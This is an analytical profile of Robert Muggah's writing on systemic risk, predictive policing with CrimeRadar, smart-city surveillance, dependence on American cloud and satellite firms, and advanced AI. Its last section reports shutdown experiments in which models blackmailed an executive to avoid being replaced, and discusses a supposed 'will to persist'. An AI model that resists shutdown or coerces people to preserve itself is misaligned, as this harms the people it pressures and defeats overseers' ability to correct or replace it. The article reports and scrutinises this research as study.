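# Robert Muggah on AI, security and systemic global risk

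## Muggah's career and his idea of systemic risk

Robert Muggah is a Canadian political economist who writes about security, cities and digital technology. He co-founded the Igarapé Institute, a think tank in Rio de Janeiro, and SecDev, a consultancy that advises governments and companies on digital and geopolitical risk. In recent years he has often written about how police forces and armies use artificial intelligence (AI), how it affects the balance of power between states, and why rich countries write most of the rules for it. These subjects reflect his broader interest in systemic risk, the risk that a failure in one part of a connected system spreads and damages the whole.

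### From small arms to digital risk

Muggah's early research was about guns. From 2000 to 2011 he was research director of the Small Arms Survey, a Swiss centre that studies weapons and armed violence, according to his biography at the Global Initiative, a network of researchers on organised crime. Both of his organisations began while he was at the Survey or just after. He has a doctorate from Oxford.

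According to SecDev, Muggah started the firm in 2007 with Rafal Rohozinski and Deirdre Collings, two other Canadians who had worked in conflict zones for the United Nations and other bodies. The name is short for "security and development". In an early project close to Muggah's old field, the firm helped the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, write guidance on reducing armed violence. But the business soon moved towards computer networks. Its staff worked with Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, on the GhostNet investigation, which uncovered Chinese spying on the Tibetan government in exile and 130 other targets.

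SecDev then took on military and police work. In 2009 it formed a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis company, and with the governments of the United States, Britain and Canada. It built tools for the US Special Operations Command and the Marine Corps that gather intelligence from open sources, such as public social media posts. It set up a data science and AI team in 2017, and has since advised Facebook and TikTok on violent extremists who use their platforms. It has also partnered with the World Bank and the UN Development Programme. A separate non-profit, the SecDev Foundation, works to protect vulnerable people online.

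It is hard to tell how much of this was Muggah's own work. Rohozinski led the early network investigations. Muggah appears by name in the company's history only as a founder and, from 2022, as head of a new practice on urban security, climate change and the green transition.

The Igarapé Institute is a non-profit that does research and tries to influence policy. Muggah's World Economic Forum profile gives its founding year as 2010, while an early page by the institute gives 2011. It first worked on drug policy, public safety, peacebuilding, safer cities and cyber security, and it produced CrimeRadar, a crime-forecasting tool. Environmental crime in the Amazon has since become a central concern. Papers on responsible AI are a small part of the publication list in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), which has far more on the Amazon and climate finance.

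Muggah is the institute's chief innovation officer, a post it classes as "strategic advisory", and he does not run it day to day. Ilona Szabó, the other co-founder, is its president, and Melina Risso directs research. An Igarapé publication on AI may reflect Muggah's thinking, but it is the institute's work unless he is named as an author.

### Who pays

Igarapé depends on grants. Its revenue in 2024 was about $2.5 million, up from $1.8 million the year before. Two-thirds of the 2024 money was for specific projects. Unrestricted donations came to $720,000, and sales of services to about $17,000. Its supporters that year included the British foreign ministry, Norway's forest initiative, the Open Society Foundations, the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for Democracy, an American body that funds democracy programmes abroad. Most were governments, foundations and development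 banks, but Uber and the satellite company Planet Labs also gave support. The Igarapé Institute's *Supporters*, an older list, includes Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Carnegie Corporation's *Igarapé Inc* records two further grants, of $400,000 each, in 2022 and 2023.

SecDev, by contrast, earns its money from clients, and Muggah also has clients of his own. According to his World Economic Forum profile, he has advised "global energy and tech companies" for two decades, including ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Google and Meta, as well as the consultancy McKinsey, UN agencies and the World Bank. *Robert Muggah*, a contributor biography in Small Wars Journal, also lists Uber. At least two technology companies, Google and Uber, have both hired him and supported his institute, directly or through a subsidiary.

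None of these lists includes the size of the fees or the dates of the contracts, so a reader of one of his essays on technology companies cannot tell whether he was working for one of them when he wrote it. A consultant may go easy on his clients, and a firm that sells advice on risk does better when executives believe that risks are growing. These incentives do not refute anything Muggah has written, and in places he openly criticises the industry, but they are a reason to give more weight to the claims he supports with published data than to those that rest on his judgement alone.

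### Advising the World Economic Forum

Many of Muggah's essays appear on the website of the World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation best known for its yearly meeting in Davos. He served three terms on its Global Agenda Council on the Future of Cities and on councils for humanitarian action and conflict prevention. When he published *AI and the Global South* in March 2023, he was a member of the Forum's Global Future Council on Cities of Tomorrow. He has also advised on its annual Global Risks Report since 2018.

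These posts are advisory. The acknowledgements to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) list Muggah as one of 25 members of the advisory board, alongside academics, insurers and the head of a regional trade body. The preface thanks more than 160 experts for shaping the report. Its assessment of which risks matter most comes from a survey of over 1,300 experts, and Forum staff then write the text. An adviser cannot set the survey results, but probably has more say over the themes that staff choose for closer study. The 2026 report had six such themes, including AI. The report does not bind any government or company. It is not a statement of Muggah's own views, and his place on the board does not mean that the Forum endorses his essays, which it publishes with a notice that the views are the author's alone.

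### What makes a risk systemic

A loss is systemic when one failure spreads to others through the links between them, as when a bank fails and brings down other banks because they had all lent to one another. A bakery fire, by contrast, is a loss for the bakery's owner and customers. Callahan, Centeno, Larcey and colleagues, a group at Princeton, apply the idea of systemic risk to the whole world in *Global Systemic Risk* (2022). They define the global system as the "tightly coupled interactions" that keep information, money, goods, services and people moving. They argue that such links are old, but now tie different domains together more closely and carry things faster and on a larger scale.

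Muggah's standard example of systemic risk is the price of bread. In an essay for the World Economic Forum, *The war in Ukraine is triggering a re-evaluation of global systemic risk* (2022), he traced the wider effects of Russia's invasion. Russia and Ukraine together supplied about 30% of the world's wheat exports and 20% of its maize. The UN's index of cereal prices rose 17% between February and March 2022. Poor households spend much of their income on food, so the shock hit them hardest, in countries far from the fighting, and Muggah pointed to protests and strained public finances in places such as Egypt, Tunisia and Sri Lanka. Governments then spread the shock further, as when India restricted wheat exports to protect supplies at home. PreventionWeb's *Systemic risk*, a collection of material on disaster risk, includes India's restrictions among its examples.

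The early steps in this chain are easy to check because trade shares and prices are public figures. There is less evidence for the later steps. Muggah attributed the fall of Pakistan's prime minister that spring to food prices, but a vote of no confidence seldom has one cause. He also thought a recession in Europe and the United States was very likely. Interest rates rose as he expected, but the United States did not go into recession. Much of the difficulty in forecasting systemic risk is in judging how strongly one thing will affect another, even when the two are known to be connected.

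Muggah also uses the term loosely. In the same essay he calls the war "the most obvious systemic risk" and climate change arguably the biggest. Strictly, a war is a shock, and the systemic risk is its spread through connections. The distinction matters in practice because diplomacy might prevent the shock, whereas grain reserves or a second supplier would limit its spread even if diplomacy failed.

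### *Terra Incognita*

Muggah had made the case at greater length two years earlier in *Terra Incognita: 100 Maps to Survive the Next 100 Years*, written with Ian Goldin, a professor of globalisation and development at Oxford. The book came out in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Carnegie Mellon University's CREATE Lab supplied satellite maps and graphics made with EarthTime, its software for showing on a globe how data changes over time, according to the university's *New UK Book Provides Perspectives For Navigating Uncertain Times* (2020).

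The book covers thirteen themes, including globalisation, climate, cities, technology, violence, food and culture. The fullest account of its argument is Barragán Robles's review, *Terra Incognita. 100 Maps to Survive the Next 100 Years* (2021), published in a Mexican geography journal. According to her, Goldin and Muggah think maps are useful because they show where and when problems cluster and how they connect. Two maps of global temperature, for 1900 and 2018, show the warming between those years. Another shows that cities cover about 3% of the planet's surface and hold more than 55% of its people. Together, the maps show that most people will experience climate change in a city.

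The authors present the gains and dangers of globalisation as products of the same process. China's share of world trade rose from 0.6% in 1970 to 13%. As trade spread, incomes rose quickly, and so did inequality. Countries that depend on each other also become fragile in a new way, because trouble in one reaches the rest. Barragán Robles adds the example of the container ship *Ever Given*, which ran aground in the Suez Canal in March 2021, after the book's publication, and blocked one of the world's main trade routes for days. The pandemic also showed the benefits of connection, as researchers across the world shared work on the virus's genome and on vaccines far more easily than they could have in a less connected world.

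Goldin and Muggah want countries to cooperate more rather than disconnect. They blame short-sighted governments for leaving no room to manage systemic risks. In an interview that the Igarapé Institute's *Mapping the past and the present to anticipate a better future* reproduces in part, Goldin warned of "a very dangerous and less prosperous world" but thought people could still do much better if they learned from their mistakes. Muggah said the maps could give people a clearer sense of events and a reason to act.

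Reviewers liked the book. Barragán Robles recommends it and raises no serious objection. The promotional page for Goldin and Muggah's *Terra Incognita* carries praise from well-known academics, though one of them, the psychologist Steven Pinker, had written with Muggah before. The most useful caution comes from the economist Medhora (2022), who writes in *Take Out Your Map and Look* that maps "project our biases and unwittingly lay bare what we don't know". His example is a Babylonian clay tablet, some 2,600 years old, that shows Babylon in the middle, its neighbours around it as circles, and mythology beyond. A reviewer in *The Lancet*, in a passage reprinted in the Igarapé Institute's *Mapping our common future*, also calls all maps incomplete and influenced by their makers' values, but thinks the simplification can reveal something.

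Maps in general can show that drought and conflict occur in the same region, but not that one caused the other. This matters for the book's method because the claim that risks spread is a claim about causes. Goldin and Muggah have to supply the evidence for it in the text, with history and economics. A place with poor records may also look calm on a map only because data are missing.

### Where AI comes in

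Technology is one of the book's thirteen themes and part of the authors' explanation of how the world became so connected. Cheaper transport and better communications let countries trade with distant economies as easily as with their neighbours. The same advances also let people process and map large amounts of data, which made the book itself possible.

Muggah gave AI a more definite place in this scheme in a World Economic Forum essay, *Building an anticipatory governance strategy for an increasingly risky world* (2025). "Anticipatory governance" is his term for planning ahead for crises instead of reacting to them, and he divides it into forecasting threats, preparing for shocks, and preventing them. He first describes AI as a forecasting tool. He writes that models can now predict which small regions will suffer severe drought months or even years ahead, that algorithms can track disease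 outbreaks as they happen, and that forecasts of unrest are improving as analysts follow events and the mood on social media. He later describes AI as a source of shocks. He argues that people will lose their jobs to automation, and that governments should prepare with retraining, lifelong education and experiments with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work.

He offers no accuracy figures for any of these forecasts. Unrest is harder to forecast than drought, because drought follows measurable physical processes while unrest depends on what people decide to do, and social media posts come only from those who are online and willing to speak. SecDev has built early-warning tools, so Muggah is recommending a kind of product that his firm has made. He concedes the main limit, which is that slow bureaucracies and unwilling politicians often fail to act on warnings,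 and better AI would not change that.

Muggah's remedies conflict in one respect. In 2022 he recommended both "just-in-case" supply chains, which carry spare stock, and "friend-shoring", which moves suppliers to allied countries. Spare stock costs money but leaves trade open. Friend-shoring cuts some of the links that *Terra Incognita* credits with raising incomes, and countries that aren't allies lose business through no fault of their own. A government that takes both the book and the essay seriously still has to decide which connections are worth the risk, and Muggah gives it no rule for choosing.

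## Predicting crime and watching cities

Muggah's most detailed work on AI forecasting is about crime. In 2016 the Igarapé Institute released CrimeRadar, a free online map that estimated the risk of crime across greater Rio de Janeiro. Three years later he and two colleagues reviewed the evidence on similar tools, most of them commercial products sold to police forces, and found it mixed. In his later essays on cities, he asks what else governments and companies can do with so much data about residents.

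### How CrimeRadar worked

Crime forecasts rely on two patterns. Crime concentrates in a few places, and one crime temporarily makes another nearby more likely. In *What happens when we can predict crimes before they happen?* (2017), Muggah compares this to earthquakes, which strike along known faults and set off aftershocks. A nightclub or a street corner can correspond to a fault. Muggah says about 80% of lethal violence in Rio occurs in less than 2% of street blocks.

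To make the map, the institute first gathered more than 14 million official crime records, going back to 2010, from a state agency, the Institute for Public Safety. Via Science, a data-analysis firm, then wrote algorithms that used these records to estimate how risk varied by place, hour and day of the week. Mosaico, a local software company, designed the screens. The map showed relative risk for the week ahead. It ranked places and times against each other, and did not give the chance that a particular person would be robbed.

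The map went online in August 2016, during the Rio Olympics. In the "future" view, colours ran from green for low risk to red for high, and users could pick a time and day. The "past" view covered the previous 12 months and let users separate murders from, for instance, killings by police.

Muggah knew that such a map could harm the places it marked in red. The team removed personal details, showed risk by block instead of exact address, and left out unreliable data, including data from areas with chronically poor public services. Omitting this data avoids giving a false picture of poor neighbourhoods, but it also leaves their residents without a forecast, though some of them may need one most.

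Some residents objected anyway. In *The Making of Crime Predictions*, a study of how the app came about, Duarte (2021) argues that people make choices at every step between a police report and a risk score, and that these choices affect how others see and respond to crime. Duarte's sources include two Facebook posts from the month of the launch. One accused Igarapé of making an app that would widen criminalisation. The other complained that the criminalisation of favelas, Rio's poor and often informal neighbourhoods, was coming from all sides. Even when a forecast is accurate, residents of a red area are hurt if taxi drivers avoid it.

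Muggah presented CrimeRadar as an open alternative to the secret software that companies sell to police. He called it open-source and wrote in *Does Predictive Policing Work?*, a December 2016 essay for the Cipher Brief, that its data and methods were public. But *Crime prediction for more agile policing in cities* (Aguirre, Badran and Muggah, 2019), a case study for a UN programme on smart cities, describes Via Science's software as proprietary. Outsiders could apparently see the map and read about the method, but not inspect the software that produced the scores.

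There is little evidence that the map made anyone safer. Muggah cites a survey of "dozens of users", who said it helped them decide how to get around. In the case study, Aguirre and colleagues go much further, crediting CrimeRadar with less crime, more economic activity and even lower carbon emissions, because police cars drove less. They give no data for these claims, and the Rio version was a map for the public, not a tool for planning patrols. They also write that CrimeRadar takes in new records as they become available. Yet three months earlier, the same three authors had written elsewhere that nobody was updating the data or the algorithm, and that the website carried a warning that its predictions were out of date.

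### The police version and the missing trial

In 2018 the institute began to develop a version for police with the military police of Santa Catarina, a state in southern Brazil. Brazil's military police are the state forces that patrol the streets. The tool would show commanders where crime was likely and where their officers were, so that they could plan patrols to match. This changed the direction of a project that Muggah had promoted as a forecast for citizens. The Instituto Igarapé's *Relatório Anual 2019* (2020) also mentions work to extend its crime-prediction technology in South Africa, along with ways to limit discrimination.

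The institute planned a randomised controlled trial in Santa Catarina for 2020. Randomly chosen areas would use the tool while the others carried on as before, so a later difference between the two groups would probably be due to the tool. The researchers meant to measure crime, response times and public trust in the police, and to check for displacement, where crime moves to nearby areas instead of falling.

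The Santa Catarina trial probably never took place. The chapters on citizen security and digital security in the Igarapé Institute's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) do not mention it. An undated Inter-American Development Bank page, *Policiamento em pontos quentes*, describes an experiment in the neighbouring state of Paraná as Brazil's first randomised trial of hot-spot policing, which would be wrong if Santa Catarina had already run one. The trial may plausibly have been cancelled because of the pandemic, but the institute has not given a reason.

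The partners were able to run trials, but the two described here did not test CrimeRadar. The Igarapé Institute contributed to an international experiment on community policing, which included Santa Catarina among its six sites and found no appreciable fall in crime. Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues thank the institute and the Santa Catarina police for help with a field experiment on body cameras. The cameras made encounters between officers and the public calmer.

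The Igarapé Institute has not run its own trial and has relied on figures from elsewhere. Its page for the police version tells police departments that systems of this kind can lower crime by as much as 40%. The institute's review of the field gives no good reason to expect a reduction that large. The only 40% figure in the review comes from a report from La Plata, Argentina, that nobody had evaluated. The review also quotes a McKinsey estimate of about 10% to 11%.

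### Forecasts about places and forecasts about people

Aguirre, Badran and Muggah (2019) wrote that review, *Future Crime*, which is more careful than the institute's promotional pages. Predictive policing means using past data to estimate where crime is likely, or who may be involved, and directing police accordingly. *Future Crime* treats these two kinds of forecast separately, and the evidence for them is quite different.

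Forecasts of where crime will occur use police reports, emergency calls, and sometimes the weather or the dates of big events. The case for them starts with older research on "hot spots", which found that crime falls when police concentrate on the worst locations, and that less of it moves elsewhere than one might expect. Software can update a map of these locations daily and split it by type of crime and time of day. Aguirre and colleagues also hope the software will reduce how much officers' prejudices influence where they patrol.

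In Kent, in south-east England, 8.5% of crime fell inside the boxes that a program called PredPol drew on the map, compared with 5% inside boxes that police analysts drew. More than nine-tenths of crime still happened outside the software's boxes. A better forecast does not reduce crime unless officers act on it, and during a pilot in the north of the county they visited only a quarter of the boxes on average. Crime fell by 4%, which could easily have happened without the software.

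Trials that measured crime itself have had mixed results. In Los Angeles, a randomised trial of PredPol found an average fall of 7.4%, but the company's founders ran it. In Shreveport, Louisiana, a randomised trial of a different system found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts that used it. The Max Planck Institute found moderate effects on burglary in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. Much of this evidence doesn't show whether the software improves on hot-spot policing with an ordinary map. Aguirre and colleagues, whose institute has its own forecasting tool to offer, sensibly suggest that some small or poor police departments would do better to hire analysts and give them free software.

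A forecast about people produces a list of named individuals likely to commit a crime or become a victim of one. It can draw on arrests, criminal records, social media, age and race. The best-known example is Chicago's list of people at high risk of involvement in a shooting. Researchers at the RAND Corporation found that the programme failed to protect the people on the list, who were as likely as similar people to become victims of a shooting. But they were more likely to be arrested for one, perhaps because some officers used the list to find suspects.

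Researchers in Durham, in northern England, reported more favourable figures for a tool that assesses offenders, which was right for 98% of those it rated low-risk and 88% of those it rated high-risk. But an accurate list helps only if the police do something useful with it, and the Chicago study tested whether they did. Neither kind of forecast does much for victims of domestic violence, because, as Aguirre and colleagues point out, such violence seldom clusters in particular places or follows a clear profile.

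### The runaway feedback loop

The most serious objection to forecasts of where crime will happen is that they rely on police records, which show only the crime that police know about. Aguirre and colleagues summarise research from 2017 on the runaway feedback loop, in which police find more crime where they are sent and are then sent back there because of those records, whatever the true crime rate.

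In an invented example, two districts, A and B, have the same amount of crime, but by chance A starts with 12 recorded incidents and B with 10. Each week the patrol goes to the district with more recorded incidents and finds 4 incidents there. It goes to A in the first week, which increases A's lead, so it goes to A every week after that. In a second version, residents of each district also report 5 incidents a week.

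| Invented example | District A | District B | A's share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| After ten weeks, patrol finds only | 52 | 10 | 84% |
| After ten weeks, with residents' reports | 102 | 60 | 63% |

A's true share of crime is 50% throughout. The residents' reports bring the records closer to the truth, but the gap between the districts is 42 incidents in both versions, and the patrol never visits B. The research that Aguirre and colleagues cite reached the same general conclusion, that reports from the public weaken the loop without removing it. Real software is usually less crude than a rule that sends every patrol to the top-ranked district, and a police force that spreads out its officers will learn more about the areas it had neglected.

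Their main remedy is to label each record according to whether a resident reported the incident or an officer found it on patrol. In the example, an analyst could then exclude the incidents found on patrol and see 50 new reports from each district. This is easy and deals directly with the cause, but it works only if people in both districts are equally willing to call the police. If residents of B distrust the police and report 3 incidents a week instead of 5, the labelled data will show 30 reports from B against 50 from the other district, and B will look safer than it is. Aguirre and colleagues recognise this problem and want police to make sure that every neighbourhood trusts and uses the emergency line, which is much harder than labelling records.

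They also want outsiders to be able to audit the software, and people it harms to have a way to seek redress. Igarapé promised to make these conditions of its licence for CrimeRadar. But Igarapé makes the police department that uses the tool responsible for redress, accuracy and fairness, and keeps responsibility for audits itself. A resident would therefore have to complain to the force that sent the patrol, and an auditor would depend on the developer for access. In 2016 Muggah had called for a stronger safeguard: independent audits with protection for whistle-blowers.

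Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict, solely from a profile or personality assessment, whether someone will commit a crime. It does not ban forecasts about places, or tools that support an officer's judgement when facts already link a person to a crime. Aguirre and colleagues had called forecasts about people more controversial than forecasts about places, but asked for the same transparency and oversight for both. The Chicago results are a good argument for the stricter European approach, because an audit would have exposed the list's failure only after the arrests.

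### Smart cities

Police forecasts are one use of the data a modern city collects. A smart city uses networked sensors, devices and data to run its services, from traffic lights to water pipes. In *‘Smart’ Cities Are Surveilled Cities*, a 2021 essay for Foreign Policy, Muggah and Greg Walton cite an estimate of over a thousand smart city projects and warn that the dangers may soon outweigh the benefits. They think the insecurity of the devices is a greater danger than surveillance.

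A street camera or traffic sensor is a small computer. If it has a weak password or outdated software, an attacker may be able to use it to reach other machines on the same network, and connecting a city's services gives the attacker more to reach. This fits Muggah's idea of systemic risk. It can happen as easily to a government that respects its citizens' privacy as to one that does not. Cities need both laws that limit what police may do with camera footage and good encryption to protect it from criminals, because neither can replace the other.

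Whether insecure devices are the bigger threat depends on the city. A cyberattack on hospitals or the water supply may well be the greater danger where courts and newspapers can hold the police to account. But where a government jails its critics, a secure camera network could be more dangerous than an insecure one.

The essay's figure of 56 countries matches a 2019 count by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, of countries with smart-city platforms that use AI for surveillance. The count includes democracies and does not separate lawful uses from abuses, so it measures the spread of the technology, not the extent of repression. The essay's forecast of 75 billion connected devices by 2025 was far too high; industry estimates for that year are around 20 billion. A city can still have thousands of badly protected devices, but the problem has grown more slowly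 than Muggah and Walton expected.

### Does China export repression?

Muggah often uses China as his example of digital authoritarianism, a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor or control its population. In *Future Crime*, he and his co-authors describe a pilot in the city of Chongqing that combined facial recognition with street cameras to track suspects and predict crime. China then had 172 million state-controlled cameras. The system produced many false matches, and the authors doubted that people it misidentified had a fair way to clear their names. *Future Crime* also describes China as eager to sell the technology abroad.

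A sale does not show that the seller caused what the buyer did next. In the authors' own example, members of Brazil's newly elected government travelled to China to learn about facial recognition, so at least some of the initiative came from the buyer. Kerley, Kasenally and colleagues, in *Smart Cities and Democratic Vulnerabilities*, describe something similar in Mauritius, where a "Safe City" project with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei escaped the usual checks on public projects. Huawei supplied the equipment, but the checks that failed were Mauritian. They also report that Brazilian smart-city projects often fell short of the country's own democratic principles because officials worked in secret. (Their publisher, the National Endowment for Democracy, also funds Igarapé.)

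These cases suggest that exports partly follow demand, but ready-made equipment may still let a government watch more people than it otherwise could. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare buyers before and after a purchase with similar governments that bought nothing. If demand is the main cause, a ban on Chinese equipment will mostly send buyers to other suppliers. American surveillance technology, for example, was in 32 countries by Carnegie's count.

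### "Freedom cities"

Muggah's most recent argument about cities concerns private power. In *The New Metropolises of the Authoritarians*, a 2025 Project Syndicate essay, he and Carlo Ratti, who directs an MIT laboratory that studies cities and digital technology, attack the idea of "freedom cities". These would be new settlements with few regulations and, in some versions, a company in charge. In 2023, Donald Trump proposed building ten of them on federal land, and the technology investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen support the wider movement. The movement borrows from the economist Paul Romer, who proposed "charter cities" with their own rules to help developing countries grow.

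Muggah and Ratti mainly object that such a city replaces voters with a board of directors. Residents become customers, and rights that a citizen could defend at an election become terms of service. They point to the company towns of the twentieth century, where one firm controlled housing and services and inequality grew worse. They are open to new cities but want them to experiment with democracy, with citizens' assemblies, housing as a right and public control of data. They cite Barcelona's online participation platforms and Vienna's cooperative housing as models. Ratti co-founded a design firm that could benefit from demand for new cities of this sort.

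Advocates reply that existing cities have failed to build enough homes, in large part because of zoning rules and slow permits. They also argue that nobody has to move to a freedom city, so a badly run one will lose its residents. Muggah and Ratti acknowledge the frustration over housing but do not really answer the argument that residents can leave. The best answer is that leaving is hard for someone with a job, a home and children at school there, and that neighbours never chose the city. Muggah and Ratti mention a plan for a high-tech enclave in Greenland that critics say threatens indigenous land.

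The essay also groups together quite different projects. California Forever, a plan for a city of 400,000 people near San Francisco, would remain under state law, and its backers sought approval on a county ballot before withdrawing the measure in 2024. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is much closer to what the authors fear because it has its own regulations and arbitration courts.

They write that Próspera was short-lived and gave way to democratic protest. That was wrong when the essay appeared. The Honduran congress repealed the law behind the zone in 2022, and the supreme court declared such zones unconstitutional in 2024, but Próspera continued to operate. The company behind it argues that earlier guarantees and a trade treaty protect it, and has brought a claim against Honduras for nearly $11 billion. Próspera's survival supports their argument better than the quick collapse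 they describe, because elected legislators voted to end the zone and it was still there three years later.

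## AI as a danger to states and societies

Muggah also worries about the power that technology companies have over countries. In June 2025 he published an essay on this in Foreign Policy with Misha Glenny, a journalist known for his books on organised crime. Most of the essay is about cloud computing (renting storage and processing power in someone else's data centre) and satellites. It is relevant to AI because many organisations run their AI systems in the cloud companies' data centres.

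### The argument about American technology

In *Trump unleashing Big Tech to upend global order* (the title of a Zimbabwean reprint), Muggah and Glenny argue that even America's allies are in danger while they depend on the few American companies that run much of the world's cloud computing and satellite internet. The US government or the companies' owners can withhold these services, and Muggah and Glenny argue that events in Ukraine show they may do so.

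Muggah and Glenny's figures for market power are roughly right. They write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide more than 65% of global cloud services. Duffy's early 2026 article, *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem*, puts the three companies' share at nearly two-thirds, but only of cloud infrastructure, meaning rented servers and storage. Muggah and Glenny apply their share to a market of more than $750 billion, but that is the size of a much broader market that includes online software.

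They also write that American companies control over 90% of Europe's cloud infrastructure. This looks a little high, since industry estimates for 2025 give European providers about 15% of their home market. They are further off in counting 11,600 American satellites, which was about the total number of working satellites from all countries. Most of those belonged to one American company, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which runs the Starlink internet service.

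Muggah and Glenny cite the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American investigators demand data from American companies, as one source of the power to withhold services. The law covers data that these companies control anywhere, although the essay describes it as covering servers in the United States. A server in Frankfurt therefore offers no protection if its owner is American. Microsoft's legal director in France told the French Senate under oath that the company "cannot guarantee" it could refuse such a demand, according to The Tyee (2026). But the CLOUD Act only lets investigators read a customer's data. The power to cut a customer off comes mainly from sanctions law, which the essay does not discuss.

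### What happened in Ukraine

Muggah and Glenny call Ukraine the clearest demonstration of their argument, but they conflate several events that differ in what happened and who was responsible.

| Event | Threatened or done? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | Done: Musk refused to provide coverage for a Ukrainian attack | Musk |
| Starlink across Ukraine, early 2025 | Not done: Musk said the front would collapse without it, then promised not to turn it off | Musk |
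| US intelligence, March 2025 | Done: Washington stopped sharing it for about a week | Trump administration |
| Maxar satellite images, March 2025 | Done: Ukraine briefly lost access through a US government programme | Trump administration |

In March 2025 the US government withheld its own intelligence from Ukraine, along with images from a programme it paid for. This did real harm to Ukraine's army, but Muggah and Glenny go too far when they say it allowed Russia to retake parts of the Kursk region, where Ukraine had been losing ground for months. Withholding aid is also different from ordering a company to cut off a paying customer. Musk was acting on his own judgement when he refused Starlink coverage near Crimea, and Joe Biden was president at the time.

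Two other cases support the argument better. In June 2024 the US Treasury made American cloud companies drop their remaining customers in Russia. Duffy describes the result as lasting damage. Russia needed 30,000 new server racks a year, and forecasters expected it to add 4,600 in 2025. But Russia was an adversary under sanctions that America's allies supported. The case of the International Criminal Court is closer to the allies' situation. The Tyee reports that after Washington sanctioned a court official, Microsoft acknowledged his "disconnection". This affected one person, not a government, but most of America's allies belong to the court.

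The remedy also depends on whether the danger comes from Washington or from a company's owner. A trade deal might restrain an American president but would not bind Musk. The two can act together. The Trump administration has repeatedly pushed other countries to adopt or license Starlink during trade talks, according to Verfassungsblog's *Starlink, the Cloud, and Corporate Dependency* (2025).

Concentration is dangerous even when nobody intends harm. In October 2025 a fault at one Amazon data centre in Virginia disrupted British banking, grounded flights on two American airlines and crashed apps including Snapchat and Coinbase. Duffy uses this as an example of a known, accidental risk. It is also a good example of systemic risk in Muggah's sense, and is better documented than most of his own examples.

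### The cost of leaving

Muggah and Glenny want states to have more digital sovereignty, which is the ability to control the data, networks and computing services they depend on. But the alternatives to American technology are expensive or Chinese. Muggah and Glenny partly concede this, writing that smaller countries cannot afford to build their own systems and that most developing countries have to choose between dependence on the United States and dependence on China. China had spent more than $150 billion by 2024, by Duffy's figures, on trying to make its own chips, and had still not fully succeeded.

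A poor substitute can also be less safe. Russian companies replaced Western systems with what some of their engineers called a "zoo" of local software, and in July 2025 hackers exploited its weaknesses to force the airline Aeroflot to cancel dozens of flights. Ukraine's government made important records safer in 2022 by copying them to Amazon's servers abroad, where Russian missiles could not reach them. American companies thus protected the Ukrainian state in the war that Muggah and Glenny use as a warning.

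American companies now sell "sovereign cloud" services to worried Europeans and promise to keep their data in Europe. These promises do not free the companies from American law, as a legal analysis on Lawfare explains. A cheaper precaution for a small country would be to keep copies of its most important records on its own servers. The country would still depend on American companies for daily work, but it could recover if they cut it off.

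Governments have mostly produced plans so far. In March 2025, before the essay came out, the Dutch parliament passed eight motions, one of which called for a national cloud. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Denmark's minister of national security asked companies and public bodies to prepare an exit plan, though some people think a cut-off is unlikely. The African Union's legislative body adopted a declaration on digital sovereignty in July 2025. Celso Amorim, chief foreign policy adviser to Brazil's President Lula, said in June 2026 that his country would pick neither side and draw capital and technology from both (The Star, *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race*, 2026). This differs from the choice between two masters that Muggah and Glenny describe, although a country that uses both suppliers may be exposed to both.

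Rafal Rohozinski, Muggah's partner at SecDev, endorsed the essay. He also thinks the United States is destroying its own influence, because countries will abandon technology they no longer trust. If he is right, Washington has a strong reason not to use its power, and the companies have a strong reason to lobby against its use. A deliberate cut-off of an ally would then be less likely than the essay suggests, but that would do little to reassure a government that doubts whether the White House will act in America's long-term interests.

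### "An Inflection Point in the AI Race"

In *An Inflection Point in the AI Race*, Muggah turned from the companies to the technology. The Igarapé Institute published this bulletin, which he wrote alone, in October 2025. It is his fullest statement on advanced AI, and he is both excited and alarmed.

Much of Muggah's account concerns AI systems that did not yet exist. By artificial general intelligence, or AGI, he means a system that would match human thinking across many fields "or eclipse it altogether". Superintelligence is the next stage, but the two overlap because his AGI might already be better than people, and he gives no test for telling them apart. Alignment means making such systems act in line with human values, and misalignment means that an AI's behaviour diverges from human interests. He thinks companies spend far too little on alignment.

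Muggah's evidence that it is already a problem comes from tests in which models faced a shutdown. He writes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed "strategic bargaining", which understates what they did. In experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025, a model handling email for an invented company learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Each model tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a model would do this in ordinary use, but it does show that training had not ruled it out.

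Muggah first interprets these results cautiously, as gaps in alignment and not proof of a survival instinct. But in the next sentence he writes of "a nascent will to persist", which is much closer to the claim he has just rejected. He also mentions Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents must gather food to survive, but the paper he links to does not report that experiment. It is a 2022 philosophical essay about AI systems that seek power.

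Muggah collects published estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which range from 0.38% to 99.9%, but offers none of his own. The estimates are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes. The lowest, from a group of skilled forecasters, is for human extinction by 2100, while a 33% figure from an older survey is for any "bad" outcome. Two of them, both medians of 5%, appear to come from the same survey of AI researchers.

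### Is AI a bubble?

Muggah illustrates AI's economic promise with a forecast by IDC, a market research company, that AI will add $19.9 trillion to the world economy by 2030. He contrasts this with a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study, which found that 95% of companies' AI projects produced no measurable value. The 95% figure is much less reliable than it sounds, because the study relied on about 50 interviews, a small survey and a review of public announcements, and it looked for quick effects on profit.

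Muggah says AI may be both a bubble and a great innovation. Investors lost fortunes when the dot-com boom ended in the early 2000s, but the networks they had paid for became the basis of the modern internet. The comparison works well for power lines and data-centre buildings but less well for AI chips, which account for much of the spending and may be out of date within a few years.

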